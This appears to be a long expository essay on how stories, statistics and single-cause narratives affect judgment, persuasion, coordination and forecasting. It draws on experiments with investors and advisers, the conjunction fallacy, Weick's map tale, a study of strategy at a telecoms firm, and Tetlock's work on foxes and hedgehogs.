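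In another part of the experiment, 180 investors each chose which of two stories they thought was closer to the truth about the company's current chances, without knowing where the stories came from. One came from a human adviser, and the other was the true account, sent by a computer. The investors chose the adviser's story 49% of the time.

This means that the true account had no advantage, not that half of the investors fell for a lie, since a third of the advisers were trying to help. The advisers could see the results before they wrote, so they could usually find a false story that fitted the record at least as well as the true one. Investors who compared each story with the record therefore had little chance of telling which was true.

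Fit still affected which story people chose. In later rounds, the computer's story always gave the company's true current chances, but its date and earlier success rate were either chosen to fit the record well or picked at random. Investors were 7.8 percentage points less likely to choose the human adviser's story when the computer's fitted well. A better fit made investors only somewhat more likely to choose a story, whereas Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory assumes that people always choose the one that fits better.

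Human advisers saw the computer's story before writing their own. When it fitted well, they wrote stories that fitted better too. Advisers with an interest in misleading the investor also exaggerated less, by about five percentage points when the computer's story was the best-fitting rather than the worst-fitting. The statistical evidence for this reduction is fairly weak, but it supports the prediction that competition limits how far a persuader can distort the facts.

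An explanation can also make a claim less persuasive. Barron and Fries showed some investors only the claim about the company's current chances, and showed others the same claim with an explanation that gave the date and earlier success rate. On average, the explanation made no difference, but claims with good explanations persuaded people slightly more than bare claims did, and claims with bad ones persuaded them less. An adviser who has only a bad explanation might therefore be more persuasive without it.

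### Three protections that failed

Barron and Fries then tested three ways to protect investors, with 90 investors in each trial. Without protection, investors whose adviser wanted to mislead them misjudged the chance of success by an average of 15.3 percentage points.

| Protection | Change in the average error |
|---|---|
| Telling investors what their adviser was paid for | 0.7 points smaller |
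| Asking investors for their own account before they heard the adviser's | 0.5 points larger |
| Hiding the company's results from the adviser | 0.1 points smaller |

All of these changes are small enough to be chance.

Telling investors about the adviser's incentives made them more sceptical. But about 30% of the stories from advisers with an incentive to mislead were true, and investors couldn't tell which ones. They became more accurate when the adviser was lying and apparently less accurate when the adviser was honest, so their average accuracy hardly changed.

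This result may depend on what the advisers knew. In the trials of all three protections, they knew the true date and success rates, so an investor who ignored them lost real information. If advisers know no more than investors, investors lose nothing by ignoring them, and disclosure might work better. In 2025, Barron and Fries planned further experiments that would test this, along with an explicit warning that some advisers may bias their stories.

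The failure of the other two protections is more surprising. Investors who have already worked out their own account of the record should be harder to mislead, but with only ten results, their accounts may have been too uncertain to help much. Advisers who can't see the results can't choose a date to fit them, although an adviser who knows the true success rates can still guess roughly what the record looks like.

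For a company, then, declaring a consultant's conflict of interest or asking directors to write down their own view first may not be enough. A longer record or a comparison with similar companies could help the directors tell a true story from a false one.

### What people remember a day later

In all of these experiments, people could look at the data while they decided. At work, people often hear a figure or a story well before they decide, so what they remember also matters.

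In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024) asked people to estimate the share of positive reviews for imaginary products, first immediately after receiving information about them and again a day later. Participants received a statistic about some products, such as how many of a group of reviews were positive, and a story about others, in which one customer described what happened.

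Over one day, the effect of a statistic on people's estimates faded by 73%, while the effect of a story faded by 32%. If each had initially moved an estimate by 10 points, the statistic would still move it by 2.7 points a day later and the story by 6.8. A statistic would therefore need about two and a half times the initial effect of a story to match it a day later.

People would be more accurate if they remembered statistics better than stories, because a statistic summarises many cases and a story describes only one. Graeber and colleagues attribute the advantage of stories to the fact that people recall something more easily when it resembles whatever prompts the memory. A question about a restaurant may bring back a description of cold soup, but it has little in common with a statistic such as "14 out of 20". Information about similar products also interfered with recall.

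People should probably see the figures again when they decide. But the experiment covered only one day and products participants didn't care about. A sales director who works with the same figures every week will probably remember them much better.

### False stories after a correction

A memorable story is a problem if it turns out to be false. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) tested whether people can stop using a story once they know it doesn't apply.

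The researchers asked 1,500 people to estimate what share of analysts had a good opinion of each imaginary company. All shares from 0 to 100% were equally likely, so the best starting estimate was 50%. Participants then learned whether one analyst thought the company was good or bad. For some companies, they learned nothing else. For others, the analyst also gave reasons, such as an exceptional leadership team that attracted talented people and made sound long-term decisions.

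There was a 50% chance that the analyst was talking about a different company. Participants gave one estimate before finding out and another afterwards. If the analyst meant a different company, the information was worthless and the estimate should have gone back to 50%.

After the bare recommendation, people's estimates remained 1.3 percentage points away from 50%, in the direction of what the analyst had said. After the recommendation with a story, they remained 4.2 points away. The story therefore left about three points that the recommendation alone didn't. (This bare recommendation is the "false number" in the comparison, although it is only a single good or bad verdict.)

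In one follow-up, participants had to confirm that they had read the correction, and the story still left a gap of 4.4 points, so people hadn't simply missed it. In another, participants knew that the information was about a different company before they saw it. They never had any reason to believe the story, but it still left a gap of 3.1 points.

The tone of the stories seems to explain their effect. When Musolff and colleagues replaced the praise and criticism with more neutral descriptions, the stories had no clear effect beyond that of the recommendation alone. The researchers also recorded participants describing the companies aloud after the correction. The emotion in participants' voices matched the discredited information about twice as strongly when that information had included a story.

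They propose that a glowing description reminds people of other successful companies, and that after the correction people discount what the analyst said but not those memories. This fits Johnson and colleagues' idea that people imagine a future and respond to how it feels. About a third of the effect came from people who said the story hadn't influenced them, so asking people whether they have put a story aside is a poor check. People were also more confident in their estimates after false stories, even though those estimates were less accurate.

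An error of four points on a 100-point scale would rarely change a decision by itself. The stories were short, generic paragraphs about made-up companies. A story that people have repeated for months and used to justify a budget could be much harder to correct, but this experiment didn't test that.

### Why detail makes a forecast more convincing

Stories about the future can mislead in another way, because adding detail can make a forecast seem more probable when it must make it less so. The *conjunction rule* of probability states that two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is by itself:

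P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

The combination of A and B cannot be more likely than A, because every case in which both happen is also a case in which A happens. People who judge the combination to be more likely than one of its parts commit the *conjunction fallacy*.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone, in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In their best-known example, Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and was deeply concerned with discrimination and social justice as a student. Asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, 85% of one group of 142 students chose the second answer. That answer fits the description of Linda better, but it can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank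 teller.

Professional forecasters made a similar mistake. At a forecasting conference in Istanbul in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman divided 115 analysts into two groups. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then suspend relations.

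The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. Analysts who considered the combination gave it more than three times the probability that others gave the suspension, even though the combination was only one of the ways the suspension could happen.

Critics of this research argue that some people misread the question about Linda. When "bank teller" appears next to "feminist bank teller", a reader may take the first to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. This objection doesn't apply to the forecasters, because each of them saw only one version, but that also means no individual forecaster gave contradictory answers. Those who saw the shorter version may not have thought of an invasion of Poland. If so, their estimate was too low, and the detailed version helped the others think of a real danger.

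I think describing how an event might happen can help people notice a risk, but it can also make that one path seem more likely than the event as a whole. Someone who uses a detailed forecast to find risks should therefore also estimate how likely the outcome is by every other route.

Rewording the question can reduce the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave a higher figure for the second group. When the question was instead how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25% did. Thinking about a specific number of people seems to make it easier to see that one group is contained in the other.

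The errors grow when a plan has many steps. Suppose the furniture firm plans to win back its customers with a new range. The designers must finish on time, the factory must keep costs down, shops must agree to stock the range, customers must like it, and the competitor must not copy it within a year. If each step has an 80% chance of going well, assuming that the earlier ones did, the chance that the whole plan works is

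0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

The plan will probably fail, even though each step will probably succeed. For the whole plan to have an 80% chance of success, each step would need a chance of about 96%.

Each probability must assume that the earlier steps succeeded. If the range is good enough for shops to stock it, customers will probably like it too. If the first step had an 80% chance and each later step a 95% chance, the plan would work about 65% of the time. The calculation covers only this route to success, and the firm might win its customers back in some other way if the range is late.

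### From short tasks to boards and ministries

Most of these participants worked alone for less than an hour on a problem that had nothing to do with their lives. In the first experiment, choosing the worst possible slider setting cost people an average of only 17 cents. A board can take months over a decision, pay for an investigation and ask the people who did the work, so it may catch errors that an online participant wouldn't bother to look for.

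In other ways, boards and ministries have a harder task. Charles and Kendall told participants that no hidden factors affected the results, and Barron and Fries told theirs that the company had changed its chief executive exactly once. Nobody can give a finance minister such assurances. The minister may also have built a career on one of the competing stories, and officials may hesitate to contradict it. Participants in these experiments had no reputation to protect or superior to please, so the results can't show whether discussion in a board or ministry would correct a false story or entrench it.

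The effect sizes are therefore unlikely to carry over to real decisions. We can't use a 4.8-point shift in an estimate of an imaginary company's prospects to predict how far a persuasive chief executive could move a real board. The experiments are better evidence about the kinds of mistake people can make, especially where online participants, graduate students and professional forecasters all made the same one.

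The participants also didn't have to get a factory, a sales team and a bank to work on the same plan, so these experiments can show how much accuracy people lose by relying on a story, but not what they gain from sharing it.

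## Field evidence that a shared story helps people act

A shared story could get people to start when they would otherwise keep arguing. It could also help them coordinate, so that the factory and the sales team work on the same plan, and persist when results take years to arrive. People tend to treat these three effects as one because a successful project usually needs all of them. But a story might be quite wrong and still get a group started, whereas it has to be right about where a plan leads to keep the group following it for five years.

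### The map of the Pyrenees

The best-known case for acting on a false story comes from Karl Weick, an American scholar of organisations. In a tale he told for more than twenty years, a young Hungarian lieutenant in the Alps sends out a reconnaissance unit just before a two-day snowstorm. He fears he has sent his men to their deaths, but on the third day they return. They say they had given up hope until one of them found a map in his pocket. It calmed them, so they pitched camp, waited out the storm and then used the map to find their way back. The lieutenant looks at the map and sees that it shows the Pyrenees, hundreds of miles away.

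Weick concluded that when you are lost, "any old map will do". The statistician Andrew Gelman (2012), in *“Any old map will do” meets “God is in every leaf of every tree”*, quotes Weick's explanation of how this could work for managers. A leader whose followers are lost should give them some confidence, get them moving in a general direction, and make sure they look closely at what happens as a result. The map gets people moving, and moving gives them information they couldn't have got by sitting still. They can then correct the map or throw it away.

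This can work even if the map is no better than a guess. Suppose the furniture firm's managers have three equally likely explanations for their lost customers: the competitor's price, late deliveries and a dated range. Only one is right, and the managers can test any of them in a month by fixing that problem for a few former customers and seeing who comes back. If they act on one at random and try another whenever one fails, they will find the right one after two months on average. If they first spend three months on an analysis that identifies the right one, they will need four.

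The managers gain by acting on a story that is probably false, because they find out quickly and cheaply if it is wrong. So Weick's advice fails if the firm can't undo its mistakes, if the results take years, or if the managers see that no customers have returned and decide that they just haven't cut the price enough.

One commenter on Gelman's post defended Weick by arguing that "paralysis by analysis" can slowly kill a technology company, so its leader may sometimes do better to flip a coin and show great confidence in the result. Thomas Basbøll, a writing consultant at Copenhagen Business School, replied that nobody knows in advance when that is true. He said Weick gives managers no way to tell when a false map will do and when it will "lead you off a cliff".

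### Where the tale came from

*Substitutes for strategy research* (Basbøll and Graham, 2006) traces the tale to "Brief Thoughts on Maps", a poem by the Czech immunologist Miroslav Holub that *The Times Literary Supplement* printed in English in 1977. Weick's version matches the translation almost word for word, without the line breaks, and he usually gave no source. *Karl Weick and I* (Basbøll, 2006) quotes Weick's reply that he had lost the article containing the poem and had reconstructed the story as best he could. He wrote that if he were in the same position again, he would only add a footnote reading "source unknown".

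Holub credited the story to Albert Szent-Györgyi, the Hungarian scientist who discovered vitamin C and who served in the First World War. So did Oscar Hechter, a medical researcher who told it at a scientific conference a few years before the poem appeared. Basbøll looked for an independent record of the event and found none. Gelman's chronology shows how much the lesson changed along the way:

| When | Who told it | What the tale was supposed to show |
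|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Hechter, to scientists | An inaccurate model can give researchers the confidence to carry on |
| Mid-1980s | Weick, to a Wall Street executive | When you are lost, any old map will do |
| 1998 | Weick, in a talk | Any old story will help people solve human puzzles |

Gelman and Basbøll argue that the missing source matters to the theory as well as to Holub. Holub called it a "story from the war", but Weick called it an "incident" during manoeuvres in Switzerland, which makes it sound like documented history, though Hungarian troops had no reason to be in neutral Switzerland. Readers who don't know where a story comes from can't check its details, and a storyteller can then adapt it to almost any lesson.

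The details raise a problem for Weick's explanation. In both the poem and Weick's own version, the soldiers pitch camp after finding the map and set off only once the storm is over. This fits Hechter's lesson about calm and confidence better than the idea that people learn by moving. Another possible explanation for their safe return is that the weather cleared and they could see where they were going.

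Gelman and Basbøll's other objection is that such stories come from survivors. They invent two other versions of the story. In one, a search party finds the soldiers at the bottom of a ravine with the wrong map, and in the other, nobody sees them again. If ten lost units trusted a wrong map and nine of them died, the tenth would still come home with the same story. So the story describes something that could happen, but it can't show how often a wrong map helps.

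### Starting: five projects at a telecoms company

Better evidence comes from researchers who watched managers before anyone knew how things would turn out. In *Temporal Work in Strategy Making*, Kaplan and Orlikowski (2013) followed five strategy projects for eight months in 2002 at a large communications equipment maker they call CommCorp. They sat in on 34 formal meetings and conducted 91 interviews. The market for fibre-optic equipment had just collapsed, and the company had to decide which technologies to develop next.

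The managers disagreed about the future, the present and the past. Their estimates of the market for one new optical switch ranged from millions of dollars to several billion. Some thought the company should serve its own business units' immediate needs, while others wanted it to stay ahead in optics. Some said it had always been an optics company, and others said it had always served communication needs in general, as its name implied. More analysis couldn't settle these arguments because nobody had data on products and customers that didn't exist yet.

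Kaplan and Orlikowski found that managers could choose a new strategy only after they had settled on an account that linked past, present and future. The account had to be coherent, plausible given what people knew about the company, the technology and the market, and acceptable enough to the people involved that they would stop fighting over it.

Without a shared story, CommCorp could not decide what to do about its Lightwave project and kept paying for the old plan. By December 2001, falling demand had made the project's growth forecasts hard to believe, but nobody had another strategy to offer, so the senior managers on the company's Review Board reapproved the project and asked the team to monitor the market. A marketing manager's analysis then showed a much smaller market. By May, most people accepted that optics was still the future but would arrive later than they had thought, and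 the board halved the budget. By November, they had concluded that the slump was permanent, and the board withdrew the remaining funding.

Two other projects stalled for similar reasons. On Last Mile, the marketing director put people with opposing views through long meetings that he called the "meat grinder". They still disagreed afterwards, so the board made no decision and told them to resolve it themselves. On Multiservice, a project leader who had no convincing case for his idea kept finding reasons to miss the meetings where he was supposed to present it. A deadline didn't help until he and a new colleague had worked out a better case.

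| Project | Account the managers settled on | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Lightwave: optical switches for city networks | The slump is permanent, and customers won't buy technology just because our engineers like it | Stop funding it |
| Savior: products that combine networking and computing | We have always built technologies that transform the industry | Develop a radical new product on a small budget |
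| Last Mile: faster connections to users | For now, these connections will run over copper wire | Pursue broadband without optics |
| Multiservice: a bridge between old and new networks | We succeed by serving telephone carriers, and they need cheap ways to offer new services | Fund a version that one carrier agreed to test |
| Module: faster delivery of online content | One of our business units needs this now | Build it as part of a larger system |

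The Savior team came closest to following Weick's advice. After its members had spent months debating whether they would become the Dell, the Intel or the Motorola of their market, their leader picked one group of customers and told the team to solve that group's problem. "It may not be the right direction, but it gets us moving," he told the researchers. He expected the team to learn something even if the product failed.

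Kaplan and Orlikowski compare these accounts to Weick's map, but their evidence doesn't support "any old map will do", because the managers rejected several accounts. Lightwave's growth story failed because the market kept shrinking, and the first case for Last Mile failed partly because other companies were already ahead. Managers could act on an account that wasn't true, as long as it didn't contradict what they already knew.

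The evidence doesn't show that the account had to be simple, either. Simplifying the task clearly helped the Savior team, but its leader also had to give his colleagues a new version of the company's history before they would accept the plan. In general, the more work managers put into rethinking the past, present and future, the further their strategy departed from the old one. Module, which needed the least rethinking, won approval quickly but changed little. Managers later worried that it would hand control of the system to other suppliers, and they moved its further development into Savior.

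Some of the accounts were implicit, so Kaplan and Orlikowski had to infer them, and they might have assumed that people agreed on a story because they made a decision. The stalled projects lessen this concern, because the researchers could watch people failing to agree and failing to decide at the same time. Kaplan and Orlikowski also warn against generalising from five projects, all in one company during a crisis. The study is good evidence that these managers needed a shared account to change direction. It provides no evidence that the new directions were better, because it didn't measure whether the strategies succeeded, which researchers have done in trials with start-ups.

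### Coordinating: a clear picture of the goal

People who have agreed on a plan can still carry it out in incompatible ways. If the furniture firm's managing director promises "excellent service", the sales team may offer customers more choice while the factory tries to deliver faster by making fewer models.

Carton, Murphy and Clark (2014), in *A (Blurry) Vision of the Future*, argue that leaders can prevent this by describing the goal in words people can picture and by naming only a few values. "To see customers smiling as they leave our stores" gives everyone roughly the same picture, while "to become the world's leading seller of luxury goods" could bring almost anything to mind. People also agree more closely on what laughing looks like than on what enjoying something means.

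The number of values matters because people can see the same picture and disagree about its point. In one of Carton and colleagues' examples, a toy company wants its toys to make children laugh. If its leader also lists good service, outstanding performance, accountability and quality products, one employee may think the image of a laughing child is about service and another may think it is about quality. If the leader lists only one value, they are more likely to interpret the image the same way. The researchers therefore expected vivid images to help only when combined with few values. They expected this combination to give people a shared understanding of the goal, which would help them coordinate and so improve the quality of their work.

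Two studies tested the prediction that performance is better when leaders' messages combine many images with few values than when they use other combinations. One used existing records from 151 hospitals to compare leaders' statements with performance, and the other was an experiment with 62 groups of full-time employees. Both supported the prediction. The hospital study can't establish the cause by itself, since a well-run hospital may also write clearer statements. The experiment is stronger on this point because the researchers could vary the message. The researchers also found that most leaders do the opposite, stating abstract goals and long lists of values.

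This is the best evidence here that simplicity itself helps people act together. But Carton and colleagues simplified the goal, not a causal story, and a company can have a simple goal without a single-cause story. The furniture firm's managing director could tell everyone to picture a customer unpacking a desk on the promised morning and still believe that sales fell for three different reasons. The studies also can't show whether a story has to be true to help people act, because a goal is neither true nor false. A goal can still be bad, though, and a well-coordinated firm will pursue it more efficiently.

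People may not need to believe a story to coordinate around it. Kaplan and Orlikowski stress that CommCorp's managers agreed to go along with an account "for now" without reaching a consensus. The head of the technology group supported shelving Lightwave, but he said he strongly believed optics would matter again and wanted a plan for restarting Lightwave. The company could move its money without anyone having to give up their doubts.

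### Persisting: how fund managers keep their conviction

Professional investors have to act on their own judgment and then live with the results for months or years. They buy shares they think are underpriced, but if they sell at every piece of bad news, trading costs will wipe out their gains. Interviews with 52 fund managers in 2007 and 2011 became one of the main sources for Conviction Narrative Theory.

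Tuckett and Nikolic describe how one of these managers, Tristan Cooper, bought shares in a construction company worth about €2 billion. The price had fallen after a subsidiary disclosed accounting irregularities. Cooper visited the finance director, who gave him what seemed a decent explanation. He also worked out that a single loss of €60 million shouldn't matter much to a company of that size. Six months later the company disclosed another irregularity, this time of about €50 million. Cooper held on, partly because he trusted the finance director. Then he saw other investors he knew selling, and with the shares down about 14%, he sold too. The shares later recovered all their losses and then did extremely well.

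Tuckett and Nikolic conclude that Cooper's original case was correct but that he couldn't keep believing it under the strain of uncertainty. That is easier to say now that the shares have recovered. Cooper's story was that the company had made one mistake and fixed it, and a second irregularity was evidence against that story. If a third had followed and the company had failed, his decision to sell would look like good judgment.

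Tuckett and Nikolic break Cooper's story down into five linked claims, including that the company's plan would work and that other investors would eventually notice, so it wasn't especially simple. The rules managers used to find such opportunities were much simpler, such as looking for shares hit by rumours that might be exaggerated or for companies "sitting on piles of cash". These rules help a manager decide where to start looking among thousands of companies, but they are little help in deciding whether to keep an investment.

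To act, managers have to deal with their doubts. *Irreducible Uncertainty and its Implications* (Tuckett, 2013) analysed how 40 managers explained their decisions. Nine in ten gave at least one reason why an investment was attractive, eight in ten gave at least one reason not to worry about it, and seven in ten gave both. Tuckett takes this as evidence that a convincing story combines the two. But if managers gave each kind of reason independently, about seven in ten would give both anyway (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72). The figures show that both kinds of reason are common, but not that managers need both to act.

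Chong and Tuckett (2014), in *Constructing Conviction through Action and Narrative*, supported the interviews by observing managers at work. They argue that managers have to keep renewing their conviction through what they do and through the people around them. Cooper renewed his by visiting the finance director, and lost it when he watched his acquaintances sell. According to an article from the CFA Institute (2013), a professional body for investors, the interviewers found most of the managers "rather thoughtful and modest", so most weren't simply overconfident.

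The interviews are good evidence that stories help investors stick to decisions, but they include no comparison of returns between managers who held on and managers who gave up. Cooper could have held the shares for years because he believed a false story, but he would have made money only if the company was sound or if other investors came to think so before he sold.

The truth of a story matters more for persisting than for starting. A team that acts on a wrong guess can find out within weeks, but the conviction that helps people persist can also stop them from noticing that they should change course. Tuckett and his colleagues looked for signs of this "divided" state in news stories about Fannie Mae, a company central to the American mortgage market. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the stories expressed less and less anxiety relative to excitement, even after news that the housing market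 was in trouble. The researchers chose Fannie Mae knowing what had happened to it, so the pattern doesn't prove that anyone could have used it as a warning. But it fits the idea that a shared story can keep a whole market committed long after the facts no longer support it.

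## The forecasting record of experts with one big idea

The interviews with fund managers don't show how often their stories came true. Finding that out requires collecting forecasts and checking them later. Philip Tetlock, an American psychologist, did this for people who comment on politics and economics for a living. He began in the mid-1980s, continued for almost twenty years, and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Experts who explained the world through one big idea made worse forecasts than experts who drew on many smaller ones.

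### How Tetlock collected and scored the forecasts

Tetlock recruited 284 experts, including journalists, economists, foreign policy specialists and intelligence analysts. They typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience in their field, according to Collins in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock asked them, for example, whether apartheid in South Africa would end peacefully and whether Quebec would secede from Canada.

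For each question, an expert divided ten points among three outcomes. For economic growth, the outcomes might be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, and above 3.25%. An expert who gave them 2, 5 and 3 points was stating probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%.

Published counts of the forecasts in Tetlock's study differ. The blog ayjay (2010) gives the widely repeated figure of 82,361, but Tetlock's later count, in *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), is about 29,000. The larger figure probably counts every probability separately. Each answer contained three probabilities, so 82,361 probabilities would come from about 27,500 answers, close to Tetlock's count.

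Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and *discrimination*, which is how well a forecaster's probabilities separate the events that happen from those that don't. Suppose three sales managers at the furniture firm each forecast the same 20 deals, and 10 of them close.

| Manager | Forecasts | Deals that closed | Calibration error | Discrimination | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% for all 20 | 10 of 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
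| Ben | 80% for ten, 20% for ten | 8 of the first ten, 2 of the others | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Carla | 100% for ten, 0% for ten | 8 of the first ten, 2 of the others | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

Calibration error is the average squared gap between a stated probability and how often deals given that probability closed. Carla's is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 in both of her groups. Discrimination is the average squared gap between how often the deals in each group closed and the overall rate of 50%. For both Ben and Carla, it is (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09. The overall error, called the *Brier score*, is the average squared gap between each forecast and what happened, counting a closed deal as 1 and a lost one as 0.

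Anna's forecasts are perfectly calibrated but useless to a firm that has to decide which customers to visit. Carla sorts the deals as well as Ben, but her false certainty raises her overall error from 0.16 to 0.20. If she said 80% and 20% instead, her error would match his.

### How the experts did

The average expert barely beat a "chimp", Tetlock's name for a rule that gives every outcome the same probability. Experts were also overconfident. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's radio programme, that things they were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time.

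The comparison with the chimp is somewhat unfair to the experts. Collins reports the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that Tetlock chose hard questions and sensible answers. Random guessing therefore could not put a third of the probability on an absurd outcome, such as growth of a million per cent. Experts also did far better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates. The British politician Michael Gove cited Tetlock's findings when he said during the Brexit campaign that the country had had enough of experts, but the study gives no reason to think that people without expertise would forecast better.

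Tetlock then looked for what separated the better experts from the worse ones. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, reports that education, years of experience, access to classified information and political leaning made no significant difference. Famous experts did slightly worse than obscure ones. Experts' style of thinking had the clearest relationship with accuracy.

He named the two ends of this scale after a line by the Greek poet Archilochus, which the philosopher Isaiah Berlin had made famous: the fox knows many things, but the hedgehog knows one big thing. *Hedgehogs* apply one organising idea to almost everything. For some the idea is free markets, for others socialism or imminent environmental collapse. *Foxes* combine many partial ideas, distrust grand theories and change their minds more readily.

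Tetlock used a questionnaire to place experts on the scale. He asked whether they thought of themselves as hedgehogs or foxes, whether they saw politics as more like a clock or a cloud, whether they disliked questions with many possible answers, and whether they could usually see how both sides in a conflict might be right. The labels are therefore based mainly on how experts described their own thinking, and most people fall somewhere between hedgehog and fox.

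*Foxes vs Hedgehogs* gives the results on a combined score, where higher is better and the average expert gets 0:

| Forecaster or rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Statistical models that combine several past trends | 0.07 |
| Predicting, cautiously, that the latest trend will continue | 0.035 |
| Predicting the same thing more boldly | 0.025 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Average expert | 0 |
| Equal probabilities for every outcome | −0.01 |
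| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Base rates from the recent past | −0.025 to −0.045 |

Hedgehogs, the experts with one big idea, forecast less accurately than random guessing would have. The worst hedgehogs' forecasts explained less than 7% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best foxes, who draw on many ideas, and an average of 47% for the statistical models. The gap between foxes and the best models is larger than the gap between foxes and hedgehogs, so a government with good data would gain more by using the models than by replacing its hedgehogs with foxes. But these models need a long series of past data, which doesn't exist for questions such as whether Quebec will secede.

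Forecasts from base rates did surprisingly badly. The recent past seems to have been a poor guide to how often events would happen in these years. A rule that used the base rates for the whole period, including events still to come, did only as well as the average expert.

Hedgehogs forecast less accurately inside their own field than outside it, while foxes forecast more accurately inside theirs. Hedgehogs with extreme political views also did far worse than moderate hedgehogs, but extremism made little difference among foxes. If hedgehogs were just less able, their knowledge should still have helped them a little. It seems more likely that they used it to build a better case for what they already believed.

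Another of Tetlock's findings could help explain this. Hedgehogs hardly changed their minds when events surprised them. Experts had estimated in advance how likely various events would be if their view was right and if it was wrong, so Tetlock could calculate how much a surprise should change their confidence in that view. Foxes changed theirs by 59% of that amount and hedgehogs by 19%. If an expert's confidence should have dropped from 80% to 40%, a typical fox would have ended up at about 56% and a typical hedgehog at about 72%. In some exercises, hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong.

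The other finding applies to foxes as well. Almost all the experts calculated the odds as if their own view was certainly correct. Suppose an analyst is 70% sure of a theory on which a coup has a 90% chance of happening. On the rival theory, it has a 20% chance. The analyst should say

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69

An analyst who forgets about the rival theory will say 90%. With these made-up numbers, the mistake is about as large as the average expert's overconfidence. Even a story that is probably true can therefore distort a forecast, because the forecaster leaves out what would happen if the story is false.

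### Objections to the fox and hedgehog result

Tetlock found a correlation between thinking style and accuracy after trying many other characteristics. Nobody randomly assigned experts to think like foxes, so the foxes could have forecast better for some other reason. This is less likely because he ruled out some of the alternatives, including education and experience, neither of which was related to accuracy.

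Caution alone cannot explain the foxes' better scores. Someone who moves every forecast closer to the middle will look better calibrated without knowing any more about the world, but will not improve at discrimination, as Ben and Carla's identical scores show. Foxes did better on both, so they must have been somewhat better at telling which events would happen.

Tetlock's study compared two kinds of experts, hedgehogs and foxes, and both kinds sometimes explain an event by one cause and sometimes by several. The study is therefore good evidence against trusting someone who uses the same idea for everything, but weaker evidence against any particular single-cause story.

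Collins reports that many hedgehogs defended their forecasts by saying they had almost been right, or that they had made "the right mistake" because it is safer to warn of a disaster that doesn't come than to miss one that does. Almost none thought near misses should also excuse their opponents. Tetlock tried changing the scoring to allow for these defences, but hedgehogs still did worse.

A more serious defence of hedgehogs is that they may be better at predicting rare, large changes. An expert who always expects things to stay roughly the same will score well in most years but miss an event like the fall of the Soviet Union. Some hedgehogs objected that Tetlock's questions covered too short a period for the trends they saw to show up. Tetlock replied that the hedgehogs believed in very different trends, only a few of which could be right. It is easy to find someone who predicted a revolution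 after it has happened, but hard to pick that person out beforehand from everyone predicting other revolutions.

Recent forecasts about AI give the hedgehogs some support. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. People with excellent records on geopolitical questions underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. The leaders of AI companies, who look like the hedgehogs in this comparison, were only a little too optimistic, although they also knew things about their own products that outsiders didn't. A single trend over a short period can't show that hedgehogs usually forecast large changes better, but it does show that people who are very good at ordinary questions about elections and wars can be too slow to recognise a big change.

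Hedgehogs are also more useful in a group. The average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes', because the hedgehogs' extreme mistakes were in different directions and partly cancelled out. The hedgehog average beat 95% of individual hedgehogs. The fox average beat only about 70% of individual foxes, who were already doing some of this averaging themselves. A board could therefore get good forecasts from directors who each have one big idea, as long as those ideas aren't all the same.

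Bold claims may be good for public debate even if they are inaccurate. Tetlock agrees that experts are good at asking questions and imagining possible futures. To show why broadcasters like hedgehogs, the experts with one big idea, he compares two experts on Saudi Arabia. One confidently explains why there will be a fundamentalist coup, and the other says that there are sources of instability but the most likely outcome is no change. The first expert is more interesting and might make officials think about a danger they had ignored.

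This helps only if people later find out who was right. A pundit can keep predicting a coup "in the coming years" indefinitely, whereas a forecast of a 60% chance of a coup by the end of next year is just as interesting and viewers can check it. Attaching dates and probabilities to bold claims takes very little away from the debate, though some experts might be invited on television less often as a result.

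### When experts imagined many futures

People who go wrong by believing one story might do better if they thought of more. Tetlock tested this by giving some of his experts scenario exercises, in which they considered many detailed ways the future could turn out.

In one exercise, at around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec, Tetlock asked experts how likely Canada was to break up. Their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to 1, as they should. He then split the outcomes into detailed paths involving election results, the referendum, economic downturns and how bitter the dispute became, and asked for the probability of each. Only one of the paths could happen, so these probabilities should also have added up to 1, but the average total was 1.58, and for foxes it was 2.09.

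This is related to the error of judging a detailed event more likely than the simpler event that contains it. Each path sounded possible when the experts considered it alone, so they gave it some probability without taking enough away from the others. Foxes seem to have been more prone to this because they were better at imagining how each path could come about, while hedgehogs dismissed the paths that didn't fit their theories.

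Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 100% doesn't correct the error. Suppose an expert thinks a country has a 10% chance of breaking up. The expert is then given an exercise that lists six ways for it to break up and two ways for it to stay together, and assigns 10% to each way of breaking up and 45% to each way of staying together, for a total of 150%. Dividing everything by 1.5 brings the total down to 100%, but the estimated chance of a break-up is now 40%, four times the original estimate, because the exercise's designer listed more ways for it to happen.

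Even after Tetlock's foxes adjusted their probabilities to add up to 1, their forecasts still differed from their original ones and were no more accurate than the hedgehogs'. The exercise made the foxes less accurate, although they already considered other possibilities, and did not change the accuracy of the hedgehogs, who most needed to consider them.

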